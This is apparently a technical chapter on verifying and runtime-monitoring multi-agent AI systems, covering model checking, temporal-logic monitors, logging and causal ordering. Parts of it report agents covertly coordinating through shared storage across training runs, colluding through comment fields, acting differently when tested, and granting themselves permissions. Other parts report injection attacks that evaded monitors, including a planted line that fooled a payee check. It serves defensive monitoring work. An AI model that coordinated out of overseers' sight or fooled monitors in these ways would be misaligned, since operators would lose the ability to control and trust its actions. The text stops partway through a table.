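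One remedy is to count the robots doing each activity instead of tracking each robot. For robots that search for food, Dixon describes a model that records only how many are searching, grabbing, returning, depositing or resting. Ignoring timers, this model has about 4.6 million states for 100 robots, while a model that tracks each robot has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. But the counts don't show which robot is lost or where it is.

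### Proofs for any number of agents

The failure with three robots doesn't show whether a larger swarm would stay together. Checking one size after another can't settle this, because behaviour can change with every added member, so a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation might fail with eleven.

Parameterised verification means checking whether a property holds for every number of agents. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that this is undecidable in general, because a row of *n* simple agents can act as *n* cells of computer memory and together run any program that needs no more than *n* cells. The claim "no group, however large, ever reaches the end of the program" is then true exactly when the program runs forever. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs forever for every program.

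Researchers can verify some swarm designs without fixing the number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, track a few agents exactly and merge all the others into one abstract agent. The abstract agent's state records which local states are occupied, but not by how many agents, so the model stays finite however large the swarm is. If a property holds in this model, it holds for every swarm with more agents than the few tracked exactly.

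If the property fails in the simplified model, the failure may come from the simplification, so the procedure looks for a cutoff, a number of agents at or above which the verdict stays the same. Some systems have no cutoff, and the search may never end. For the alpha algorithm, on a 5 × 5 grid and without collision avoidance, the search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of three. Since the property fails for three robots, it fails for every larger swarm. Checking individual swarm sizes directly took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and ran out of time at seven.

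"Fails" means that at least one bad run exists, not that bad runs are common. In the simplest bad run, one robot sets off in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction. If *n* robots each choose one of four directions at random, the probability of this is 4*n*/4ⁿ, which is about 19% for three robots but about 10⁻²² for 40. Other bad runs may be more likely, but the verdict doesn't show whether they are.

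Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, turn the question round and look for properties that appear only when a swarm is large enough. They define a property as emergent if there is a threshold *t* such that every swarm of *t* or more agents has it. This is narrower than the engineers' usual sense of the word, because the property has to persist at every larger size. Their procedure finds a suitable number in three steps:

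1. Build an abstract model, again with a few agents tracked exactly and the rest merged.
2. List the paths through it, cutting a path short once a loop has repeated so often that the formula cannot distinguish further repetitions.
3. Count how many agents each remaining path needs, and take the largest number.

The property either holds for every swarm of at least the threshold size or fails for all of them, so one ordinary check at that size is enough. If the property fails the check, it does not emerge.

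Although the general problem is undecidable, this procedure always finishes because it applies only to a restricted kind of system. Agents in the model react to which actions their neighbours take, but not to how many neighbours take them, so adding agents can only add possible behaviour. This restriction excludes some important group failures, such as a service overloading above 2,000 requests a second, because they depend on totals that the model leaves out.

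Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to the beta algorithm, an improved version of alpha, on a 5 × 5 grid to find out whether large swarms guarantee that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The procedure gave 16 as the size to check. They write that a model checker "would return false" for this size, so the property does not emerge. They left building the tool to future work, and checking 16 robots could be demanding, since their other method timed out at seven robots.

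Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano) allows agents to act at random, but the problem remains undecidable and the procedure is only partial. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network but choose actions with an ordinary program. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers an experimental version of MCMAS for open systems, which agents can join or leave. These extensions bring the theory closer to current AI agents, but they still require a precise description of how an agent chooses its actions.

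### Simulate, count and bound the error

Herd, Miles and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces*, describe exhaustive checking of detailed simulations with many agents as generally far beyond the capabilities of model checkers, and monitor individual traces instead. In statistical model checking, an engineer runs the simulation *n* times, checks the property on each run, and uses the share of runs that violate it to estimate the probability of a violation.

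The estimate comes with a bound on its error. If the true probability of a violation is *p* and the measured share is *p̂*, then for independent runs Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

The engineer chooses a margin of error, ε, and an acceptable risk, δ, that the estimate misses by that much or more. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *n* gives

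*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), this is ln(40)/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so the engineer needs 18,445 runs. If 424 of them violate the property, the measured rate is 2.3%, and the engineer can be at least 95% confident that the true rate is between 1.3% and 3.3%.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a swarm of 40 robots needs no more runs than a swarm of three, although each run takes longer. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, but reducing the risk from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles it, to 38,005. PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, offers this method. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004) presents knowing the number of runs in advance as an advantage for engineers.

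The bound is conservative. *Confidence Intervals*, a help page for another model checker, UPPAAL, explains that the bound also covers measurements that can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a run either satisfies the property or doesn't. Fewer runs are often enough for such yes-or-no results, especially when failures are rare.

If an engineer sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With a failure rate *p*, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3. For example, 3,000 runs without a failure put the rate below about 0.1%. The general formula would require about 1.84 million runs to estimate a rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

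A failure rate below 0.1% may still be too high, because a system that does 10,000 jobs a day could fail nearly ten times a day and stay below that rate. The runs also have to be independent. In the OpenAI incident, notes left in one run reached agents in later ones, so 3,000 runs of that kind would not have been 3,000 independent trials.

No finite simulation can show that a robot will be connected infinitely often, so an engineer has to check a property with a time limit, such as "a robot that loses contact regains it within 1,000 steps". The simulator also has to assign a probability to every choice, including those a real opponent would make deliberately. If the simulated opponent chooses at random, the result may greatly understate the danger from a real one.

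A simulation, like any other model, can be unrealistic. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes checking a swarm at four levels: a formal model of the whole swarm, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots. If the levels agree, a result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications, although all four could share a mistaken assumption about where the robots will work.

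### Why the guarantees weaken for language models

No one can list exactly what a language-model agent will do in each state, because small changes in wording can affect its behaviour, as they did for the pricing agents. An engineer could model the agent's usual behaviour, but a proof based on that model would not cover cases where the agent behaves differently.

Free text in messages is similarly hard to check. A checker can explore a protocol with five kinds of message, such as offer, counter-offer, accept, reject and disclose, but not every text that an agent might put inside an offer. Two agents that exchange only valid offers could still use a comment field to collude on price.

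An agent's partners change too. Proofs for any number of agents generally assume that the agents are copies of a known template, but an agent on an open network meets agents from other developers, and their behaviour may change with the next update. By 2026, more than 150 organisations had adopted Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents that Google announced in 2025, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026).

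Engineers can get a statistical guarantee without a formal model by running the real agents. But the bound applies only to the mix of situations they sampled. If users bring different tasks, or if agents behave differently when they recognise a test, 3,000 runs without a failure may be a poor guide to the failure rate in use. Large samples also take a lot of compute. The scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues built for teams of assistants used about 46 million tokens each with an Opus 5 team, so 3,000 runs of similar length would use nearly 140 billion.

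### What engineers can still prove

Engineers can avoid having to predict what a language model will do by assuming that it may take any action the surrounding software allows. A proof under this assumption holds however the model behaves. It can cover only properties that the software enforces, but these include some of the most important ones.

In the example of the shared file, suppose that A and B are now language-model agents that may try to write at any moment. If the lock is only an instruction in their prompts, the engineer cannot prove that they will obey it. If the file server enforces the lock by rejecting writes from any agent that does not hold it, the two agents can never write at the same time, whatever they try. An agent might still take the lock and keep it, but if the server also runs the queue and withdraws the lock after, say, 60 seconds, it can guarantee every waiting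 agent a turn. These proofs cover the server and its scheduler, which are ordinary programs with few states, but not the quality of what the agents write.

Engineers can check permissions in the same way. They draw an arrow from each agent to every service it can write to, and from each service to every agent that can read from it. If a path of arrows leads from one agent to another, the first can pass information to the second. In the OpenAI incident, this check would have revealed the package service as a channel between supposedly separate agents before any of them ran. Engineers would not have needed to predict that the agents would use it. However, the check covers only the access that engineers know about, so it can miss paths created by software flaws.

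The protocol between agents is a third candidate for proof, though a guarantee about its rules may not hold for the agents that use it. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that two standards, A2A (which connects agents to each other) and the Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools), specify how messages travel but do not guarantee that a negotiation ends in a sensible deal. They wrote the rules of bargaining and auctions as constraints on messages and added a layer that checks each message before delivery.

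Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two language models, selling a single item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. A theorem shows that under these rules a bidder can never do better than by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its true value in every trial, while the other usually bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. The theorem holds in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the best strategy.

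Their negotiation results are harder to interpret. With a structured protocol, both models reached a deal in all 30 trials, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation. The difference is only one or two negotiations out of 30, which could easily be chance. By the rule of three, 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. A third task, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly, succeeded only 4.2% of the time.

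## Writing rules that a monitor can check

A proof about a file server or an auction does not cover what agents choose to do within the limits of those systems, so engineers need rules that a monitor can evaluate while the agents run. Suppose an office uses AI agents to handle invoices, and an agent may execute a payment only if another agent has approved it and nobody has changed it since. Before a monitor can check this rule, an engineer must decide which recorded events count as approving, changing and executing a payment, and write the rule in a notation that gives a definite answer for every trace.

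### Temporal logic

The standard notation for these rules is linear temporal logic (LTL). It combines statements about a single event, such as "this event is an approval", with operators that describe the order of events. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any such statements.

| Operator | Name | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later event |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later event |
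| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every event before that |
| O φ | once | φ is true now or was true at some earlier event |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every event after that |

"Once" and "since" look backwards. They suit rules about permission, because a monitor has a record of the past but not of the future. For a single payment, and ignoring for now who approves it, the office's rule is

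G(execute → (¬change S approve)).

In words, whenever an agent executes the payment, an approval has come first and no change has followed it.

The formula φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event. The monitor can therefore store one bit, "approved and unchanged", and update it at each event instead of searching the whole trace. An approval sets the bit and a change clears it.

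### The payment rule, step by step

The full rule also has to identify agents and payments. For agents *a* and *b* and a payment *p*, it is

G ∀*a* ∀*p* [execute(*a*, *p*) → ∃*b* (*b* ≠ *a* ∧ (¬change(*p*) S approve(*b*, *p*)))].

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Whenever any agent *a* executes any payment *p*, there must be a different agent *b* whose approval of *p* is still in force. One bit is no longer enough, so the monitor keeps a list of valid approvals for each payment:

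- When an agent approves a payment, the monitor adds that agent to the payment's list.
- When any agent changes a payment, the monitor empties the list.
- When an agent executes a payment, the monitor reports a violation unless the list contains somebody else.

Here is a trace with two agents, A and B, and two payments, 17 and 18.

| Event | Approvals in force for 17 | Approvals in force for 18 | Verdict |
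|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B approves 17 | B | none | Not yet decided |
| 2. A executes 17 | B | none | Not yet decided |
| 3. B approves 18 | B | B | Not yet decided |
| 4. A changes the amount of 18 | B | none | Not yet decided |
| 5. A approves 18 | B | A | Not yet decided |
| 6. A executes 18 | B | A | Violated |

Event 6 breaks the rule because the only valid approval is A's own. The simpler formula would have accepted it. The verdict is permanent because, even if B approves payment 18 afterwards, the trace still contains an execution that lacked approval at the time. The monitor can never return the verdict "satisfied", because an agent could always execute another payment without approval.

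However, the monitor raises no alarm if A executes payment 17 a second time, because B's approval is still in force. The formula is still a faithful translation, since the office's original sentence does not forbid paying twice either. The engineer needs a separate rule to forbid repeat payments.

### Three verdicts

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) define the three verdicts exactly, treating the recorded trace as the beginning of an endless one. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "violated" if none does, and "not yet decided" otherwise. For example, "some agent eventually approves" is satisfied at the first approval, whatever happens next.

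A monitor cannot always work out the verdict on a rule from the verdicts on its parts. For example, before the first event, both halves of "eventually *a*, or eventually not *a*" are undecided, but the whole rule is already satisfied because any event will make one half true. Both halves of "eventually *b*, or eventually not *c*" are also undecided at that point, but so is the whole rule.

One solution, called formula progression, is to rewrite the rule after each event into whatever remains to be satisfied. For example, "A approves and B later approves" becomes "B approves" once A has approved. Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that this method never gives a wrong verdict. It also finds every verdict that the trace allows, provided the program can detect when a rewritten rule has become trivially true or impossible.

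### Rules that no finite trace can decide

The payment rule is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many events. A liveness property is one that every finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. "Some agent eventually executes a payment" is a liveness property, and a monitor can confirm it once a payment occurs but can never refute it. Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of the classic theorem that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, ¬execute U approve requires that no execution comes before the first approval (safety) and that an approval eventually comes (liveness).

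A monitor can never confirm or refute some properties, such as "agents eventually execute every approved payment". A payment that has waited for a year might still go through, so the monitor can't report a violation. It also can't report that the property holds, because an agent might later approve a payment that then waits forever. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives another example, a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

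Researchers call a property monitorable if a finite trace can settle it, but they disagree about how often this must be possible. The drone paper requires only that at least one finite trace could settle the property. For example, "the first event is a login, and the drone reaches its destination infinitely often" passes this test because a trace that starts with any other event violates it at once. After a login, however, no further events can settle it. Stricter definitions therefore require that a verdict stay possible after every finite trace.

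As with simulations, engineers usually add a time limit. "Agents execute every approved payment within 24 hours" is a safety property, but the monitor needs a clock to check it, because the violation happens when no event arrives. If runs are short, the monitor can instead wait until the run ends. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents that use tools, does this with rules such as "the agent eventually cites a source after every search". Waiting does not work for a service that runs indefinitely.

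A monitor can also give provisional verdicts. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a scheme that divides "not yet decided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The payment rule is presumably true until someone breaks it, while "some agent eventually approves" is presumably false until one does. These verdicts are more useful to an operator than "not yet decided", but later events can overturn them.

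### Rules that compare several runs

OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to work independently. An engineer can check the rule "no agent reads another agent's notes" on a single trace, but only for channels that the monitor records. Independence more generally requires that nothing agent B does affects agent A. The engineer cannot establish this from one trace, because A might have produced the same answer with or without B's help, and so has to compare runs in which A gets the same task but B behaves differently.

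Properties that relate several traces are called hyperproperties. As Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, explain, standard temporal logics cannot express them, so monitors use an extension called HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several traces at once. For two traces π and π′, independence could be written as

∀π ∀π′ [G(task_π = task_π′) → G(action_π = action_π′)].

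Here "task" covers everything the operator gives A, and "action" is what A does. If A gets the same task in two runs, it must act the same way in both. This version is too strict for language models, because they can answer the same prompt differently by chance. Engineers would have to hold the randomness constant or compare how often A takes each action over many runs.

Checking hyperproperties also takes a lot of memory and computation. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) points out that a monitor must store the traces and recheck the growing collection as new ones arrive. If a rule compares traces in pairs, a thousand traces make 499,500 pairs. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce memory use by storing the shared beginnings of traces only once.

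More data can cancel an apparent violation. Some security rules allow random behaviour but require that, for every two runs, a suitable third run exists. A missing third run may still happen later. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) shows that adding the right runs can repair any violation of one such rule, so a monitor can never be sure that the system breaks it.

Coordination can depend on an even more demanding property, common knowledge. If several robots must leave a narrow aisle together, each may need to know the signal to leave, know that the others know it, know that the others know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) shows that HyperLTL cannot express common knowledge, and introduces a logic that can, by referring to whole sets of traces. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) shows that monitors can check a large class of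 these properties, though the details depend on how the system runs.

### Ways to specify interaction

Plain LTL is compact and well studied, and monitoring it takes little computation, but it has no variables. So an engineer would need a separate copy of the payment rule for every payment and every agent that might execute it, and most payments do not exist yet when the engineer writes the rules.

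First-order temporal logic adds variables such as *a*, *b* and *p*, so it suits rules about who did what to which object, and when. The monitoring tool MonPoly uses a version that also measures time, so a rule can require consent less than 24 hours old or allow at most two adjustments of a device in six hours. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic for a building rule structured like the payment rule. An agent may set a temperature above 28 only if someone has switched on maintenance mode and nobody has switched it off since.

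Such formulas become awkward for a long conversation in which each message determines what may come next. Trace expressions describe the whole conversation as a pattern of messages, built from sequences, alternatives, repetitions and parts that may interleave. According to *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019), researchers first devised them for monitoring multi-agent systems. They can describe patterns that the grammars used for programming languages cannot. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) reports that checking is still usually fast, taking time proportional to the length of the trace.

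*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A component copies every message between agents to a monitor. If a message does not fit the pattern, the monitor reports a violation and a special agent warns the agents involved. Under one protocol, a staff member who asks the assistant to validate a proposed allocation must respond to the result, for example by accepting or declining the allocation, before raising anything else.

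A log in the later journal version of *RV4JaCa* shows a similar case. The assistant suggested bed 2233 for one patient and asked for confirmation. The staff member instead asked whether another bed would suit a different patient. The monitor flagged the message, and the assistant apologised and asked for an answer to its earlier question. By then another agent had started checking the second bed, so the monitor detected the change of topic but did not prevent the check.

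The hospital's other protocol is

{let *ag1*, *ag2*; question(*ag1*, *ag2*) answer(*ag2*, *ag1*)}*.

The asterisk means "repeat any number of times". Any agent may question any other, and the next message must be the answer. Because the rule uses variables, nobody has to edit it when a new agent joins. Taken literally, the pattern is too strict for this hospital, because the assistant sometimes has to question the optimiser before it can answer the staff member. To allow this, the engineer would have to let conversations nest or interleave, or check each pair of agents separately. Engelmann and colleagues demonstrate the system but do not measure how many violations it catches or how often it raises false alarms.

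Norms are a fourth option. A norm states who must or must not do something, when this applies and often what follows if the agent breaks it. For example, an approver must answer within a day, and if it does not, it must pass the payment to a colleague. Norms suit open systems, where nobody controls how the agents work and some violations are inevitable. They also allow anything they do not forbid, whereas a protocol rules out every sequence that its designer did not include. To check a norm, engineers still have to express it in terms of observable events, often in temporal logic, so norms do not avoid the problems of translation.

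### Formal rules against recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested formal rules on recorded runs of AI agents. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. Another 483 came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and devices.

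The rules flagged the harmful final step in 347 of the STAC chains (71.8%). On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call. Because they raised so many false alarms, the rules could help people choose which runs to review but could not safely block actions on their own.

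These results provide little evidence about temporal logic. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so every risky action broke a rule, and a simple list of forbidden actions would have done equally well. In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. But in τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask before they change anything, users gave permission first in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

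Rules that did use the history were more precise. One flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. It raised false alarms in 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 when every unapproved transfer was flagged, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample is tiny, but across all the models in AgentDojo the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and added none. These results show that history matters, but the recorded runs mostly involve one agent, so how well such rules work for groups is still unknown from this data.

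A monitor cannot detect some harms from the order of actions alone. To detect bad advice, for example, it has to read the advice. On R-Judge, a collection that includes misinformation and unsafe advice, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

### When one formalism is not enough

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) splits each policy into rules about place, time and the meaning of text. In its main example, an agent organises medical evacuations. It obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo description to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks acceptable on its own, so to refuse the last one, a monitor must combine the earlier marking, the aircraft's location and the meaning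 of the cargo description.

The researchers tested the monitor on nine attacks and nine harmless runs. Seven attacks succeeded when it used only one of the three kinds of rule, and three succeeded with the best pair. With all three kinds, no attack succeeded if the monitor blocked possible violations as well as definite ones. If it sent possible violations to a person instead, it refused eight of the nine attacks. It refused no harmless runs under either policy. In 400 randomised variants, the full set of rules again made no mistakes, while the best pair missed 27.7% of attacks. But the researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks, and their text monitor only looks for listed words, so an attacker could defeat it by paraphrasing.

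They also give a mathematical reason for separating the rules about place. Suppose a rule forbids any chain of open channels from a patient's record to an unauthorised computer. First-order temporal logic cannot express "a chain of any length" in one formula that works for networks of every size. If the network has a known maximum size, an engineer can write out all the possible chains, but may have to revise the formula as the network grows.

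Ferrando reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment with an agent that repairs computer systems. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checked where reports were going and whether they contained a secret. Of the 34 decisions in the test, six were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they stopped all six and blocked no safe ones. Ferrando therefore argues for a shared event stream to which engineers can attach different kinds of monitor. The experiment supports combining methods for these requirements, but it used scripted actions and does not estimate how often real agents break such rules.

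### From words and messages to facts

All these notations depend on two translations, and an error in either can make a correct monitor give wrong results. The first is from plain language to a formal rule. In the payment rule, "another agent" could mean an agent other than the one that executes the payment, as in the formula above, or other than the one that last changed it. If B changes a payment and approves it, and A then executes it, the trace satisfies the first reading and violates the second, and temporal logic can't determine which one the office meant.

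Elkoussy and Perez avoid automatic translation by having people write rules directly in terms of the tools an agent can call and the inputs those tools accept. For their benchmark, they could also generate rules from a correct run of each task. Avoiding translation removes one source of error, but somebody still has to decide what the correct procedure is. Running several monitoring tools on the same rule doesn't show whether the rule is right. In the replay study, four monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, which is good evidence only that they evaluated the formula correctly.

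Testing a rule on varied examples can expose errors that a single hand-written test misses. In the evacuation study, two parts of the system looked up the same permission under different names. The hand-written attack that opened a forbidden channel did not expose the mismatch, because it included no permission for either part to find. Randomly generated harmless runs exposed it, because the monitor wrongly refused all 33 that opened a legitimate channel.

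Monitors also need raw messages and tool calls translated into facts such as approve(B, 17). In the replay study, Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names and got 47 of 54 names exactly right. One keyword for approvals, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Across four ways of sorting the tools, with the same formulas, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

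Free text is harder to check. If agent B writes "fine by me once the supplier confirms", a monitor that searches for approving words might record an approval that B never gave. Engineers can avoid this by making approval a separate action that records the approver, the payment and the amount. The approver's identity matters because in the evacuation study the agent could at first grant itself the permissions it needed, until the researchers changed the system to accept permissions only from others. Where a monitor has to interpret text, Kekatos and colleagues mark the result as presumed, so that an uncertain reading cannot produce a definite violation on its own.

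Engineers also have to decide which details to keep. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked approvals to incidents, an approval for one incident allowed a report about another. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, discarding irrelevant events can make an old approval look recent. "Execute" is also ambiguous because it could mean requesting a payment or completing a transfer. If a gateway blocks event 6 in the payment example, the request still broke the rule but no money moved. The payment rule also assumes one complete, ordered trace, which is hard to obtain when each agent sees only part of what happens.

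Finally, attackers may be able to influence the facts that a rule checks. In the replay study, one planted line made the attacker's payee look familiar in 94% of the banking runs that the payee rule had flagged. The researchers then accepted a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack in every test without changing detection or false alarms, but it would not help if an attacker controlled the lookup tool.

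## Recording interactions and checking them across agents

A monitor can apply the payment rule to a complete, ordered trace, but each agent's harness logs only that agent's own steps, often on a separate machine with its own clock. Engineers have to decide what these logs contain and where to collect them. They must also work out which events could have influenced which others, because an approval that has not yet reached an agent cannot justify that agent's payment.

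### The event record

Suppose agent B approves payment 17 and tells agent C, which will execute the payment. An engineer needs more than the text of B's message to check the payment rule or investigate a problem.

| Field | Example | Why a monitor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | B, C | To establish who approved and who could have known |
| Verified identity | B's own login | To stop an agent approving its own payment under another name |
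| Content | "Approved, €400" | To compare what B approved with what C paid |
| Tool call and result | Approval request, accepted | To tell an attempt from a completed action |
| Shared object | The record of payment 17 | To connect agents that never exchange messages |
| Version | Version 1 of that record | To notice a change made after the approval |
| Prompting event | A's request for approval | To follow a chain of events backwards |

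It is easy to lose track of which agent took an action. In the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login for the package service, so the login alone could not show which agent had written a note.

Current tools record some of these fields much better than others. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that logs usually include the inputs, results and timing of each model or tool call. They less often include the permissions behind an action or the links between agents. If one log shows that B sent a message and another shows that C received one, an investigator needs an identifier common to both logs to know that it was the same message.

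Shared memory needs similar care, because an agent may use a stored claim long after another agent wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each item with its source, the time it was written and any later changes. It also recommends tracking which agent introduced a claim, which agents checked or reused it, and which message carried it.

### Influence without messages

Agents can cooperate without sending one another anything. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for intermediate results. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298, which total 34, and the second had to add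 the digits of 659838, which total 39. Both had to report the product of the two totals, 1,326, but neither was given the other's number.

With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a version of the experiment that another researcher built independently, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store that looked and worked the same, they never succeeded in either version. A log of messages between the agents would have been empty in every run, including the successful ones.

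The behaviour depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". In all 50 runs with this instruction, an agent read something that another had written. Without it, this happened in one run out of 50 in both versions of the experiment. In those runs, the agents looked at the store only once, at the start, when it was empty.

Claude Sonnet 5 agents rarely coordinated, mostly because they seldom saved their halves of the answer. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, both agents answered correctly in 48 of 50 runs in one version and all 50 in the other. In a mixed group, a model like this might start using notes that other models leave.

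OpenAI found a similar sequence in its training runs. Agents often left their first notes as a memory aid or to test a system, and some of the agents that came across these notes inferred that other agents were present. The first note may be harmless, so a monitor that flags only obviously suspicious messages could miss the start of the process.

Abrahamsson and colleagues advise operators to separate agents' stores, or at least give each agent its own area, and to log every access. A monitor can then report whenever an agent reads a value another agent wrote, provided the log records who wrote each value. The store in the experiment did not show agents this information.

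Such a report justifies a closer look but does not prove cooperation. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. The first agent then read 77 where it had saved 52, noticed that the value was wrong and submitted its own answer. An investigator would have to check whether the value an agent read affected what it did next.

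The volume of data can also be a problem. The part of the package service that held the main message board in July contained about 20 million files and folders, according to METR. About 1.2 million of these held the agents' messages and shared files, mostly in small fragments that METR had to reassemble.

### Where to collect the records

Engineers can collect events in the agent framework, at a gateway in front of the tools, or in the operating system. Each collection point misses different events.

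| Collection point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Instructions, model replies and tool calls | What scripts and other programs do once an agent has started them |
| Tool gateway | Requests from all connected agents, including blocked ones | Actions that bypass the gateway, and most of the context behind a request |
| Operating system | Programs that start and stop, and files that they read or write | The purpose of an action, and some kinds of data transfer |

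*AgentSight* (2025) describes a gap between framework tools and operating-system tools. Framework tools trace what an agent set out to do but not what happens outside its process. Operating-system tools record those outside actions, but their records do not show whether the task was harmless or malicious.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, tested how much a framework log can miss. Their monitor works inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and marks every process that belongs to an agent. The mark then spreads by four rules:

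- A program that a marked process starts is also marked.
- A file becomes marked when a marked process writes to it.
- A process becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked program ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An independent program on the same machine later read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a widely used framework tool, recorded the agent's steps but could not trace the chain of events past the file, because nothing passed its trace identifier to the second program. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the monitor and two types of processor. In a separate stress test, it slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

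The result shows that the method works as designed on one scripted chain, but not how often it would catch real agents passing information. The method can also suggest links that do not exist, because it marks a parent process even if that process never uses the result of the program it started. It does not follow data through memory-mapped files (files that a program uses as if they were part of its memory), network connections or the timing of actions, and its marks disappear when the machine restarts. The agents in the July incident worked in separate sandboxes and met through a network service, so this version would not have tracked information they passed through that service.

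The most useful record for a shared service is probably the service's own log, which can cover every agent that uses it. Engineers can match its entries to the framework log to find out what an agent was trying to do, and to the operating-system log to find out which program made the request. Wang and colleagues found that few systems combine internal and external records in this way.

### Causal order and vector clocks

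Combining all the records by sorting them by time is difficult because clocks on different machines differ and some records have no times. The transcripts that METR received gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, so METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. It could check its method against exact times for only 20 tool calls.

Causal order does not depend on clocks. One event comes before another in this order if the same agent did both and did the first one earlier, or if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt. A chain of such steps also puts its first event before its last. If neither of two events comes before the other, they are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

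Vector clocks let a computer work out this order. Each agent's harness keeps one counter for every agent in the group, all starting at zero, and follows three rules:

1. At every event, add one to the agent's own counter.
2. When the agent sends a message, attach all the counters.
3. When a message arrives, compare its counters with the local ones and keep the larger of each pair. Then add one to the agent's own counter, because the receipt is also an event.

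In this example, agent A prepares a payment, B approves it and C executes it. The three numbers are the counters for A, B and C.

| Event | Clock |
|---|---|
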